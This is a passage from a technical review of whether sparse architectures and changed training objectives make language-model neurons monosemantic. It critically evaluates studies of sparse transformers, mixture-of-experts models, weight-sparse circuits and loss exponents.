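The sampling also favours strong activations, because passages are selected in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires on them. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on 100 tokens that fit its description and at strength 1 on 250 that don't. Then 71 percent of its firings are off-topic, but only 20 percent of the sampled active passages would be, and a perfect judge would give the neuron a score of 0.9. This is still a better test than looking only at the strongest examples. A description may also name two unrelated things, in which case a neuron with two meanings could score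 1.

The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One fires on planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", one on loud noises, and one on the word "lesson" when a character has learned one. But if 14 percent of all neurons were mixed, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5 percent of the time.

The displays also include weaker activations. At about a tenth of its maximum, the "lesson" neuron fires on "learned that", a looser version of the same idea. Another neuron fires on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. At a tenth of its maximum, it fires on the "It" of a sentence about how foolish it was to throw a telephone away, which has no obvious connection to surprising revelations. So at least some neurons have weak activations that don't clearly match their strong ones, even though TopK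 removes most of the weak activations a layer would otherwise have.

High AutoInterp scores are also surprisingly easy to get. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose output directions had to stay close to random starting directions. Their features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for those of fully trained autoencoders. When the researchers instead fixed the weights that determine when a feature fires, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. The test therefore depends on when a unit fires and gives little information about whether the model uses it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders can even get similar scores on a trained transformer and one with random weights.

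This is less worrying for the Sparse Transformer, because its neurons are parts of the model itself and nobody has to ask whether a second network invented them. There is also some evidence that they do what their descriptions suggest. For a prompt about a hungry character looking for something, the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to give 95 percent of that probability when the researchers switch off all the others. One of the 11 responds to hunger, and setting it to minus five times its usual activation sharply lowers the probability of "eat", "eating" and "ate". (ReLU never produces a negative activation, so this intervention is rather unnatural.)

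Among 16 such prompts, 15 needed at most 49 neurons to reach the 95 percent level, and the median was 12. Small circuits like these make a prediction easier to follow. But they don't show that each neuron has a single meaning, since a neuron that helps predict "eat" here could do something unrelated in another story.

### Compressing a clean layer

Korznikov and colleagues compressed the middle layer of this model from 8,192 neurons to 1,024. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalised error of 0.078, but each of its neurons drew on about 150 of the originals. The researchers measured this by recording which original and new neurons tended to fire together.

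If each new neuron had simply taken over eight originals, it would have drawn on only those eight, so the much larger number fits superposition. But the method may exaggerate that number, because eight original neurons usually fire together, and a new neuron that responds to one of them will also appear associated with the other seven. The same problem affects the finding that originals that often fire together overlap more in the new layer. If two originals always fired together, their measured associations would be identical even if the new layer represented them separately.

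The weights give better evidence of real mixing. The researchers averaged the originals' weight vectors, counting each according to its association with a given new neuron. These averages had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the new neurons' actual weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

The experiment supports the idea that a shortage of neurons is a cause of polysemanticity, but the copy had both fewer neurons and no TopK rule, so either change could have contributed. The dense language model with 8,192 neurons shows that neurons can be unclear without the rule even when there are many of them. A dense copy with 8,192 neurons would show how much of the mixing came from the narrower layer. A copy with 1,024 neurons and K = 8 would show whether the shortage still mixes features when only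 a few neurons can fire at once.

The Sparse Transformer also allows a rare test of sparse autoencoders, the method that Bricken and colleagues chose instead of sparse architectures. Korznikov and colleagues trained one on the same layer's outputs, giving it the correct number of features and the correct K. On average, the closest learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with a neuron's true outgoing weights. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's outputs from its inputs, reached 0.709. If the neurons are the right units for describing this layer, finding them after training is hard even when the number of features and K are known.

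### What this means for the argument against sparse architectures

The Sparse Transformer is strong evidence, at least for small models and simple text, against Bricken and colleagues' conclusion that sparse architectures are not a viable way to get clean neurons. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that no architecture can make a language model fully monosemantic, because a model with a score of 0.866 could still have many mixed neurons.

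Their one-hot models may have turned out differently partly because eight neurons fire here instead of one. Features that occur together, such as a character's name and a feeling, can therefore each have their own neuron. Eight active neurons out of 8,192 can form about 5 × 10²⁶ different sets, which leaves room for much superposition, yet the neurons mostly kept clear meanings.

Perhaps 8,192 neurons are enough to represent children's stories without much superposition. Korznikov and colleagues say that the neurons specialise in surface patterns of grammar, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions, and that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of this size. Bricken and colleagues' main model had far fewer neurons and was trained on far more varied text, and their one-hot models may have had just as few.

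But simple text and a wide layer are not enough by themselves. *TinyStories* (2023), the paper that introduced the stories, reports preliminary evidence that small models trained on them are easier to interpret. Yet the dense model with 8,192 neurons scored only 0.667. The neurons seem to have become clear because the layer was both wide and sparse.

The argument from cross-entropy concerns sparse layers with too few neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a model with such layers (256 neurons per layer, K = 8), but their table omits its AutoInterp score, which would be the most informative comparison. A low score would suggest that sparsity makes neurons interpretable only when there are enough of them, as the calculations for one-hot layers imply, while a high score would be a much more serious problem for the argument. All 35 models have been released, so anyone could measure the score.

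### Codebooks, an earlier one-hot test

An experiment from October 2023 comes closer to the one-hot case. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) started with trained transformers and added a list of learned vectors, called codes, after some of the transformers' components. The model compares a component's output with every code and replaces that output with the sum of the k most similar codes. It then continues training on cross-entropy, plus a squared-error term that keeps the codes close to the outputs they replace.

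A code is either present or absent, so it can't carry information in its strength or have a second meaning when weakly active. With k = 1, each list of codes behaves like a one-hot layer.

The researchers tested this on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which leads to ten others at random. Their small transformer had 128 neurons in each MLP layer, but 10,000 codes. In the later layers, many codes stood for one state, or for one digit following a particular state. When one of the codes for a state was active, the machine was in that state 97.1 percent of the time on average. The figure was 70.5 percent for the best single neuron, with its threshold set to catch the same share of cases. Replacing the active codes with those for another state also made the model predict as if the machine were in that other state.

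So one-hot units can have clear meanings under a loss that is mostly cross-entropy when there are far more units than features, as the earlier calculation predicts. The squared-error term may also have helped. But even with 10,000 codes, the loss rose from 1.179 to 1.269, and the share of valid transitions in the model's own output fell from 97 to 64 percent. Using 20,000 codes with 128 active at a time brought that share back to 96 percent.

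For ordinary text, Tamkin and colleagues used k = 8 and put codes only after the attention heads. This raised the loss of a model with 410 million parameters from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as for an ordinary model with 160 million. They chose codes that looked interpretable and tested how well they matched simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2. The average precision of these codes was over 30 percent higher than that of the best neurons. Some codes are therefore much clearer than any neuron for the same pattern, but we can't estimate from this test how many codes have several meanings, because the codes weren't chosen at random.

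### Sparse models trained on broader text

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 24 layers on 20 billion tokens from a broad collection of educational web pages, rather than on stories. They gave the residual stream a privileged basis by applying TopK after each layer except the last two, keeping 64 of the stream's 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates. They call these coordinates neurons, although they are not the neurons inside an MLP layer.

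In a model with 24 layers and 2,048 coordinates, sparsity raised perplexity from 9.33 to 11.63. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so the loss rose by 0.22.) An ordinary model with half as many coordinates had a perplexity of 11.76, so sparsity again had about the same effect as halving the width. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would give about 25 percent, the sparse model's accuracy was 33 percent, compared with 64 percent for the ordinary one. The researchers nevertheless conclude that performance did not materially suffer.

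They tested every coordinate for meaning with two measures. The first, token entropy, is low when a coordinate responds to few different tokens. It was about 6 to 7 in the sparse layers and mostly between 8 and 9.5 in the ordinary model. If the logarithms are natural, a value of 6 to 7 is equivalent to responding equally to between 400 and 1,100 tokens. The sparse coordinates are therefore more selective, but this is hardly proof that each has a single meaning. Some of the drop in entropy is automatic, because setting small activations to zero leaves each coordinate responding to fewer tokens. Applying TopK to the ordinary model's activations, only for measurement, would show how much.

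The other measure, semantic entropy, has a more basic problem. It measures how much similarity varies across all pairs of tokens that strongly activate a coordinate. A coordinate that responds to closely related words gets a low value because all the similarities are high, but one that responds to ten unrelated words could also get a low value because all the similarities would be near zero. The sparse models' lower values, 3.0 to 3.7 compared with about 4.3, therefore can't show that the coordinates had single meanings.

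Takahashi and colleagues also increased single coordinates while the model wrote a story. Increasing one coordinate, which they had labelled "work" from the tokens that activate it, made the text turn to engines and power plants. Increasing another filled the text with number words. These effects are evidence that some coordinates are specialised, but the researchers chose coordinates with low semantic entropy and labelled them by hand. Nobody has run an AutoInterp-style test on a random sample of coordinates from these models, which would be the most useful comparison with the Sparse Transformer.

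### Weaker sparsity and smaller gains

Two further projects trained models on TinyStories with less drastic changes, and the neurons improved less. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) used a sparsity rule only during training. Extra weights selected which neurons and attention units stayed active, and training minimised the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one with this selection and one without it. The researchers then removed the extra weights, so every neuron could fire again.

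They asked GPT-4o mini to describe each neuron and predict its activations, then measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. The training rule raised the average correlation from 0.41 to 0.46, but it also raised perplexity from 5.73 to 6.66. They also trained models that selected only one unit at a time but did not score those models' neurons. Scoring them would still not be a true one-hot test, because half of the training objective comes from the unrestricted model, as do the activations being scored.

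*Training for Interpretability*, an essay about one person's experiments, describes a six-layer model in which TopK let 10 percent of neurons fire. A measure of how many types of context activate each neuron fell by about 30 percent, while perplexity rose only from 19.8 to 20.5. The author judged nine of 20 neurons clearly monosemantic, compared with five of 20 in the ordinary model, but that difference could easily be due to chance. About 35 percent of the neurons never fired on the test data.

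The Sparse Transformer allows only 0.1 percent of neurons to fire and reinitialises the dead ones, which may be why its improvement is larger than that of the essay's model. But the measures are too different to compare directly, and the essay's model may instead have had too few neurons.

### Choosing among very many neurons cheaply

If clean neurons require very wide layers, the cost of finding the active ones becomes important. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, published a design in June 2026 that makes this search much cheaper. A separate gating network chooses eight neurons, and the layer computes

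output = Σ gᵢ (w_inᵢ · z) w_outᵢ,

where z is the layer's input, gᵢ is the gate for neuron i, and the sum covers only the chosen neurons. The full layer adds up several such groups. The gating network arranges the neurons in a square grid and calculates one score for each row and each column, so it can choose among a million neurons using only 2,000 scores. The Sparse Transformer would have to calculate a million totals.

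The neurons have no activation function. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, adding ReLU or either of two similar functions worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Schug also compared the new layer with two ordinary MLP layers and two mixture-of-experts layers, and it had better perplexity for the same amount of computation at four budgets, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. The largest models used less than 0.1 percent of their MLP parameters on each token. Extreme activation sparsity therefore doesn't have to make a model worse for its computing budget, even on varied text.

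Schug studied interpretability in a separate four-layer model trained on TinyStories. He compared the full set of chosen neurons and their gates for each token with the sets for other tokens. Character names had similar sets, as did forms of "to be", and the set for "dog" resembled those for other animals. He also took sentences such as "The turtle was", which usually ends with "slow" in the stories, and replaced the gates with those from a sentence about something else. This moved the prediction partway towards the other sentence's ending.

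These tests show that combinations of neurons have meaning, which we would also expect under superposition. A single neuron could belong to the sets for animals, verbs and punctuation, and the sets would still form sensible groups. Schug did not test whether each neuron has only one meaning. Such a test would have to examine more than the inputs for which a neuron is chosen, because without an activation function, w_inᵢ · z can be positive or negative. A neuron chosen only for animals could therefore still push the prediction in opposite directions for different animals.

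## Mixture-of-experts and weight-sparse language models

A mixture-of-experts layer offers another way to have many neurons without running them all. It replaces one large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. If the router gives expert i the weight gᵢ, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where gᵢ is zero for every expert the router leaves out. In the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, each of these layers has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, and eight experts run on each token. The layer therefore has 98,304 neurons but computes only 6,144 of them at a time. Companies use this design mainly because it makes large models cheaper to run, so clearer neurons would be a free side effect.

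The design could reduce the pressure to share neurons because it provides far more neurons than an ordinary layer that needs the same computation, and because the router separates many features by sending their tokens to different experts. But nothing limits how many neurons fire inside a chosen expert. Most current experts use a gated activation function whose output is almost never exactly zero, so nearly all of the 6,144 neurons are active at once, compared with at most eight per layer in the Sparse Transformer. An expert can therefore still represent many features in superposition.

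### Superposition in toy experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adds a router and experts to the toy network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its ordinary network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions. The other versions divide the same 20 dimensions among four, ten or twenty experts, of which one, two or five run on each input. Each active expert compresses and reconstructs the whole input, and the network sums the reconstructions, weighted by the router.

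They measure superposition as the number of features per dimension. A fully represented feature has a direction of length 1, so the sum of all the squared weights is roughly the number of features the network represents. Dividing it by the number of dimensions gives a value above 1 if there is superposition. For a network with experts, the formula is

(1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m,

where k is the number of experts that run, pₑ is how much the router uses expert e, ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of that expert's squared weights, and m is its number of dimensions.

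The ordinary network had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts increased. However, the ordinary network's reconstruction loss was lower at every level of feature rarity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though this gap narrowed with more experts.

Part of the fall in superposition may come from the formula itself. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that an expert runs, which would sum to k across experts, and as the expert's average weight after routing, which would sum to 1. Under the second definition, the factor 1/k alone would divide the result by two with ten experts and by five with twenty.

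Another count in the paper avoids this problem but is less encouraging. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks from ordinary random weights, each with ten experts of ten dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no feature free of superposition, and experts averaged only 0.7 such features each.

In theory, a model with enough experts could remove superposition by giving every combination of features its own expert. But with 100 features and at most five present at a time, this would take about 75 million experts. A one-hot layer has the same problem with features that overlap.

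These experiments do not test the argument from cross-entropy, because the networks minimise squared error. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition". Most of their networks, like the original toy network, have no neurons in the usual sense, so there are no neuron meanings to count.

### Finding a concept with one neuron

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used sparse probing to study real language models. For a concept such as "this token is part of a superscript", they collect tokens that fit it and tokens that don't. They then pick the k neurons whose average activations differ most between the two groups, and train a simple classifier to tell the groups apart using those neurons alone. If one neuron works almost as well as 64, the concept has something close to its own neuron. If the classifier needs many neurons, the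 concept is probably spread across them.

The researchers compared six mixture-of-experts models (OLMoE-1B-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.7-Flash and Mixtral-8x7B) with six ordinary ones (OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Ministral-3-3B and Pythia-12B). The 58 concepts came from grammar, computer code, the typesetting language LaTeX and word form. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

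The gap between the experts and the ordinary models was largest with a single neuron, where the experts often had near-perfect scores and the ordinary models scored poorly. Scores were higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of them, scored higher than ordinary models but lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 percent. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing pushes neurons towards single meanings, though they do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

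The comparison favours experts in several ways. Each concept's score comes from the best-performing expert anywhere in the mixture-of-experts model, or from the best layer of an ordinary one. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so the search over experts is more likely to find a suitable neuron, but also more likely to turn up a high score by luck.

The comparison between OLMo models is a check on whether size alone explains the result. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters on each token. But OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons and OLMo-7B has only about 350,000, so the result may reflect OLMoE's larger number of neurons rather than the routing.

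The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. The original samples had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but the filtered samples may not. If 90 percent of the tokens that reach an expert fit the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.95. Unless the researchers rebalanced the filtered samples, some of the high scores could come from the router's selection of tokens rather than from any neuron.

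A more basic problem is that sparse probing can miss when a neuron has several unrelated meanings. Suppose a neuron fires for every superscript and for all Korean text, but the test tokens come from English physics papers. The neuron will identify superscripts perfectly despite its second meaning. The method measures whether one neuron is enough to find a concept, which superposition often makes harder, but not how many other concepts activate that neuron. The results are therefore stronger evidence that experts spread each concept across fewer neurons than they are that each neuron has one meaning.

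### The case that experts remain polysemantic

Korznikov and colleagues wrote in their paper on the Sparse Transformer that the active units in mixture-of-experts models "remain polysemantic", citing *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025). That paper proposes adding two loss terms to make experts differ more. Its six evaluation metrics cover accuracy, prediction error, how evenly the router uses the experts, and how clearly the experts and their tokens separate. None of them measures what a neuron responds to, so the citation does little to support the claim.

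There is better evidence about whole experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 learned features that best predict when the router picks each expert. They then sorted the descriptions of these features into about 50 topics. The features for one expert covered 11.3 topics on average in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random features would cover about 16.6. Experts are thus more coherent than chance, but they hardly specialise in one subject each. (A coherent broad subject such as medicine could span several of the 50 topics, so even a well-organised expert might cover more than one.)

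Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that unrelated features rarely occur together, so they interfere less if they share an expert. The second is that training usually includes a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. If a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the penalty pushes tokens about the same subject into different experts. The second explanation resembles the cross-entropy argument, in which the best one-hot neurons fire about equally often, but here the objective directly rewards even use of the experts.

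*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) also describes single experts as polysemantic, based mostly on earlier research. Its own evidence is about the sequence of top-ranked experts that a token passes through. Across nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, tokens with identical sequences often have related meanings. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible sequences, so a sequence can be very specific even if each expert in it has many uses. Meaningful sequences therefore don't show that each expert has a single meaning, and the same is true of the sets of neurons in Schug's models.

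Some evidence suggests that individual experts can have one clear use. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe several hundred experts, and most of the descriptions identified new examples with an F1 above 0.8. One expert, for instance, closes brackets in LaTeX. But all the examples, including the new ones, came from the 40 text sequences, out of about 62,500, on which each expert had the largest effect, so an expert could have one clear use in those sequences and many others elsewhere.

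A polysemantic expert doesn't necessarily have polysemantic neurons. An expert that handles both Korean text and citations could use separate neurons for each. Finding out would require comparing the number of features each expert handles with its number of neurons.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders with about a million learned features on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and calculated how much each expert contributed to each feature. In layer 30, 62 percent of the features had exactly one main contributor, meaning an expert responsible for at least a fifth of the feature's activation on average. That is about 5,100 features per expert, or between six and seven for each of its 768 neurons. This ratio is only a rough estimate, because the researchers chose the number of learned features and a large autoencoder can divide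 one feature into several. But it suggests that the neuron shortage persists inside experts.

Zhuo and colleagues found that most experts' features concentrated on a few themes, such as Java and Android programming, front-end web code, or geography and weather. This is more coherent than Lasy and colleagues' results suggest. The two groups studied different models and asked different questions, since the features an expert writes may differ from those that cause the router to choose it.

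Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons in six models. They scored each neuron's importance by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and compared the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer across nine kinds of text, such as code, Chinese and medical questions. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent. Chance would give about 6 percent.

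On average, 28 to 40 percent of the neurons important for one kind of text were important for no other kind, so most mattered for at least two. Some of this overlap doesn't imply several meanings. A neuron for question marks would matter in many kinds of text while having one meaning, and some of the nine groups differ only in whether the questions are multiple choice. Zhou and colleagues show that the neurons are partly specialised, but not how many unrelated things each one responds to. Describing randomly chosen expert neurons and checking the descriptions across each neuron's full range of activation would address the disagreement much more directly.

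Two designs change the experts to make them easier to interpret. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, MoE-X uses wide experts with ReLU and a router that favours sparse activity. Because ReLU can output exact zeros, activations inside each expert are sparser than in ordinary designs. Monet uses far more experts, so that people can edit a model's abilities by switching experts on or off. More experts could mean fewer meanings per expert, but this alone would not show that each neuron inside them has a single meaning.

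### Training with very few connections

Weight sparsity limits the connections between neurons rather than the neurons' activity. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code, using ordinary cross-entropy. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100 percent and fell during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimizer still calculated updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if its next update was large enough.

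This rule might favour neurons with one meaning because it limits the number of connections, not the number of neurons. Suppose detecting a feature takes three incoming connections and predicting its token takes three outgoing ones. Two such features use 12 connections whether they have separate neurons or share one, but a shared neuron's activation doesn't show which feature is present. Sharing saves connections only if the features have some in common. The researchers can also widen the model without increasing the number of nonzero weights, so neurons need not be scarce.

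To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it well with everything else fixed at its average activation. They call this part a circuit, and they measured its size by counting its connections. Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar training loss.

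The circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections. The first MLP layer produces two signals, one that indicates an opening quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict an error. One model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal, and the complete model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models with similar abilities made the same error.

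As in the Sparse Transformer, small circuits do not guarantee that every neuron has one meaning. Gao and colleagues checked some nodes across the full range of training text and found that some, but not all, were exactly monosemantic. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that the cause may again be a shortage of neurons, since their models have thousands of neurons while sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

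*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits may not reflect what the full model does. The search looks for any small set of nodes that performs the task, but the full model might perform it in another way. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harmed the model's performance on the task. This shows that the nodes matter, but not that they work the same way when the rest of the network is active.

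Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar abilities, both in training and in use. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Larger models can have both smaller circuits and lower loss, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a leading model. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark.

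Training also limits these models to about one in four nonzero activations, so they do not test weight sparsity alone. Removing more weights made the residual stream activations sparser even without an added constraint, which makes the two kinds of sparsity hard to separate.

### The meaning of a single weight

If each neuron has few connections, perhaps each connection has its own meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by setting one weight in an MLP layer to zero and finding the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each describing when the weight matters.

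Each program was tested by keeping the weight at zero except where the program predicted that it mattered. If the description is good, restoring the weight in those places should undo at least 75 percent of the damage caused by zeroing it, and restoring it everywhere else should undo no more than 25 percent. The program also had to apply to at most half of all tokens, which excludes descriptions like "always". The test was then repeated on text that the language model had not seen.

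| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | none | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | none | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Weight sparsity raised the share of reliably interpretable weights about sixfold, but about 90 percent of the sparse model's nonzero weights still failed the test. A weight can fail without having several meanings. Most single weights in a dense model barely affect the loss, so even a correct description of one may not pass reliably, which could account for part of the difference between the models.

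A neuron can have several meanings even when its weights have clear ones, because each incoming weight may carry a different meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim show a weight in a story model that matters mostly around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted". Its neuron could still respond to something unrelated through another weight. The sign of an activation can also carry meaning. In the circuit for quotation marks, looking only at positive activations of the second signal would miss the single marks, although most people would count the type of mark as one meaning.

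*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an automated agent that could help find neurons with several meanings. The agent proposes several descriptions of a neuron or feature, tests them on new prompts, and flags it as polysemantic if clearly different descriptions do about equally well. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also used the agent on neurons in weight-sparse transformers.

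### What each kind of sparsity changed

| Kind of sparsity | Main change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few experts run, in toy networks (Chaudhari and colleagues) | Fewer features per dimension | Squared-error loss higher by about 0.03 to 0.08, less with more experts |
| Few experts run, in language models (Herbst and colleagues) | One neuron more often identifies a concept | Many more stored parameters for the same computation |
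| Few weights are nonzero (Gao and colleagues) | Circuits about 16 times smaller at similar loss | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |
| Few neurons fire (Korznikov and colleagues) | Descriptions of random neurons are more accurate, 0.866 against 0.605 at equal loss | Eight times the width |

Of these measures, only the last comes from a random sample of neurons, so it is the closest to a count of neurons with several meanings. Routing is by far the most practical of the three methods for large models, but the evidence that it gives neurons single meanings is weaker than Herbst and colleagues suggest. There is good evidence that weight sparsity makes computation simpler, but nobody has shown that most neurons in weight-sparse models have single meanings. All the language models in the table were trained with cross-entropy loss, so an architecture can make a network much easier to interpret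 even with that loss.

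## Experiments that change the objective and keep the architecture

The language-model comparisons so far changed the network and mostly kept cross-entropy. Changing the objective in a fixed network tests more directly whether the objective drives polysemanticity. If it does, the neurons should change, and neither the number of neurons nor the activation function could explain the difference.

Experimenters can replace the main loss or add a penalty to it. Replacing it shows whether the original loss makes neurons share features. A strong enough penalty can change the neurons whatever the main loss favours, so the informative result is how much the main loss rises. Most of the penalty studies report task accuracy instead.

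### Changing only the exponent of the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran the closest published test in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They trained a network with 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons and 100 outputs to compute the ReLU of every input. Each input is nonzero 2 percent of the time. They varied the exponent the loss applies to each error.

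With squared error, the network learned half of the 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest. When the error was instead raised to a higher power (2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8), the network learned all 100 about equally well. In the fourth-power network, each feature activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons always made the second feature the network's strongest output. The combination of neurons therefore identifies the feature, so the network is using superposition.

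Higher exponents penalise a few large errors more heavily relative to many moderate ones. Suppose that ignoring half of 100 features gives an error of 1 on those 50 and 0 on the others, while sharing neurons gives an error of 0.8 on all 100. The average squared error is lower for ignoring (0.5, against 0.64 for sharing), but the average fourth power is lower for sharing (0.41, against 0.5 for ignoring).

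Cross-entropy also penalises very bad predictions heavily, so the result indirectly supports the thesis. In the earlier example with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, squared error gave the same loss whether the neuron fired for A alone or for both A and B. If we instead add up the fourth powers of the errors in the predicted probabilities, the loss is 0.167 for the A-only neuron and 0.125 for the mixed one. The fourth power favours the mixed neuron, as cross-entropy does.

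Chance is an unlikely explanation, because ten random starting points gave nearly the same results. But the network doesn't predict tokens, and its neurons can fire together, so the experiment doesn't test ambiguous grouping in a one-hot layer. Squared error also doesn't always give each neuron a single meaning. It produced superposition in Elhage and colleagues' networks, but those had biases and a ReLU on the output, which removed much of the interference, and this network has neither.

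### Penalising neurons that seem to have one meaning

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) tried to make neurons more polysemantic, in the hope of improving performance. They started from the observation that switching off a neuron that responds to French raised the loss on French text less in larger Pythia language models than in smaller ones. They hypothesised that models improve with scale partly because they rely less on monosemantic neurons. But losing one French neuron could also matter less because a larger model has several, each with a single meaning.

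Their measure of monosemanticity needs no list of features. If a neuron's activation on the current input is z, its average over earlier inputs is z̄ and its variance is S², the score is

φ = (z − z̄)² / S².

A high score means that the neuron's activation z is unusually far from its average z̄. The researchers then inhibit the neurons with the highest scores. Simply replacing z with z̄ can lead training to make these neurons fire even more strongly, because the rest of the network receives too weak a signal and the gradient update strengthens it. Their method, Reverse Deactivation, also passes z̄ forward but flips the sign of the gradient, so the update makes the neuron fire less.

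The researchers used the method mainly to fine-tune existing models. BERT's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after they tuned the method's settings. Three image classifiers gained between 0 and 0.2 percentage points before tuning, and one measure of error in a rainfall model fell by 0.02 percent. After one training update, φ had fallen by an average of 0.013 percent, compared with 0.003 percent in ordinary training. Such a small change is unsurprising because the learning rate was very small, but it is weak evidence that the finished networks had more mixed neurons.

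In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to pretraining Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Reverse Deactivation worked poorly, probably because it assumes that a neuron's activation is already useful. The researchers instead added a penalty, log (z − z̄)², on the highest-scoring 2 percent of activations in two middle layers. They chose 2 percent because it minimised the share of inhibited activations that came from inputs outside the neuron's preferred category. They trained all models for a tenth of Pythia's usual number of steps.

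Average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions rose by between 1.0 and 4.7 percent relative to the baseline, depending on the model and whether the prompt contained examples. These gains are hard to interpret:

- On ARC-Challenge, one of the three sets, all the models scored between 17 and 24 percent, although guessing would give about 25 percent.
- The paper gives two different baselines for the largest model on that set without examples, 22.5 and 23.0 percent. The penalised model also scored 23.0 percent, so its gain disappears if the second number is right.
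- On the easier questions of ARC-Easy, the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, for instance from 52.2 to 50.4 percent in the largest model.
- Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, gave the same average gain as the penalty in the 410-million-parameter model without examples.

The comparisons also omit next-token loss, the most important measurement here. If minimizing cross-entropy favors neurons with several meanings, discouraging neurons with a single meaning should barely raise that loss.

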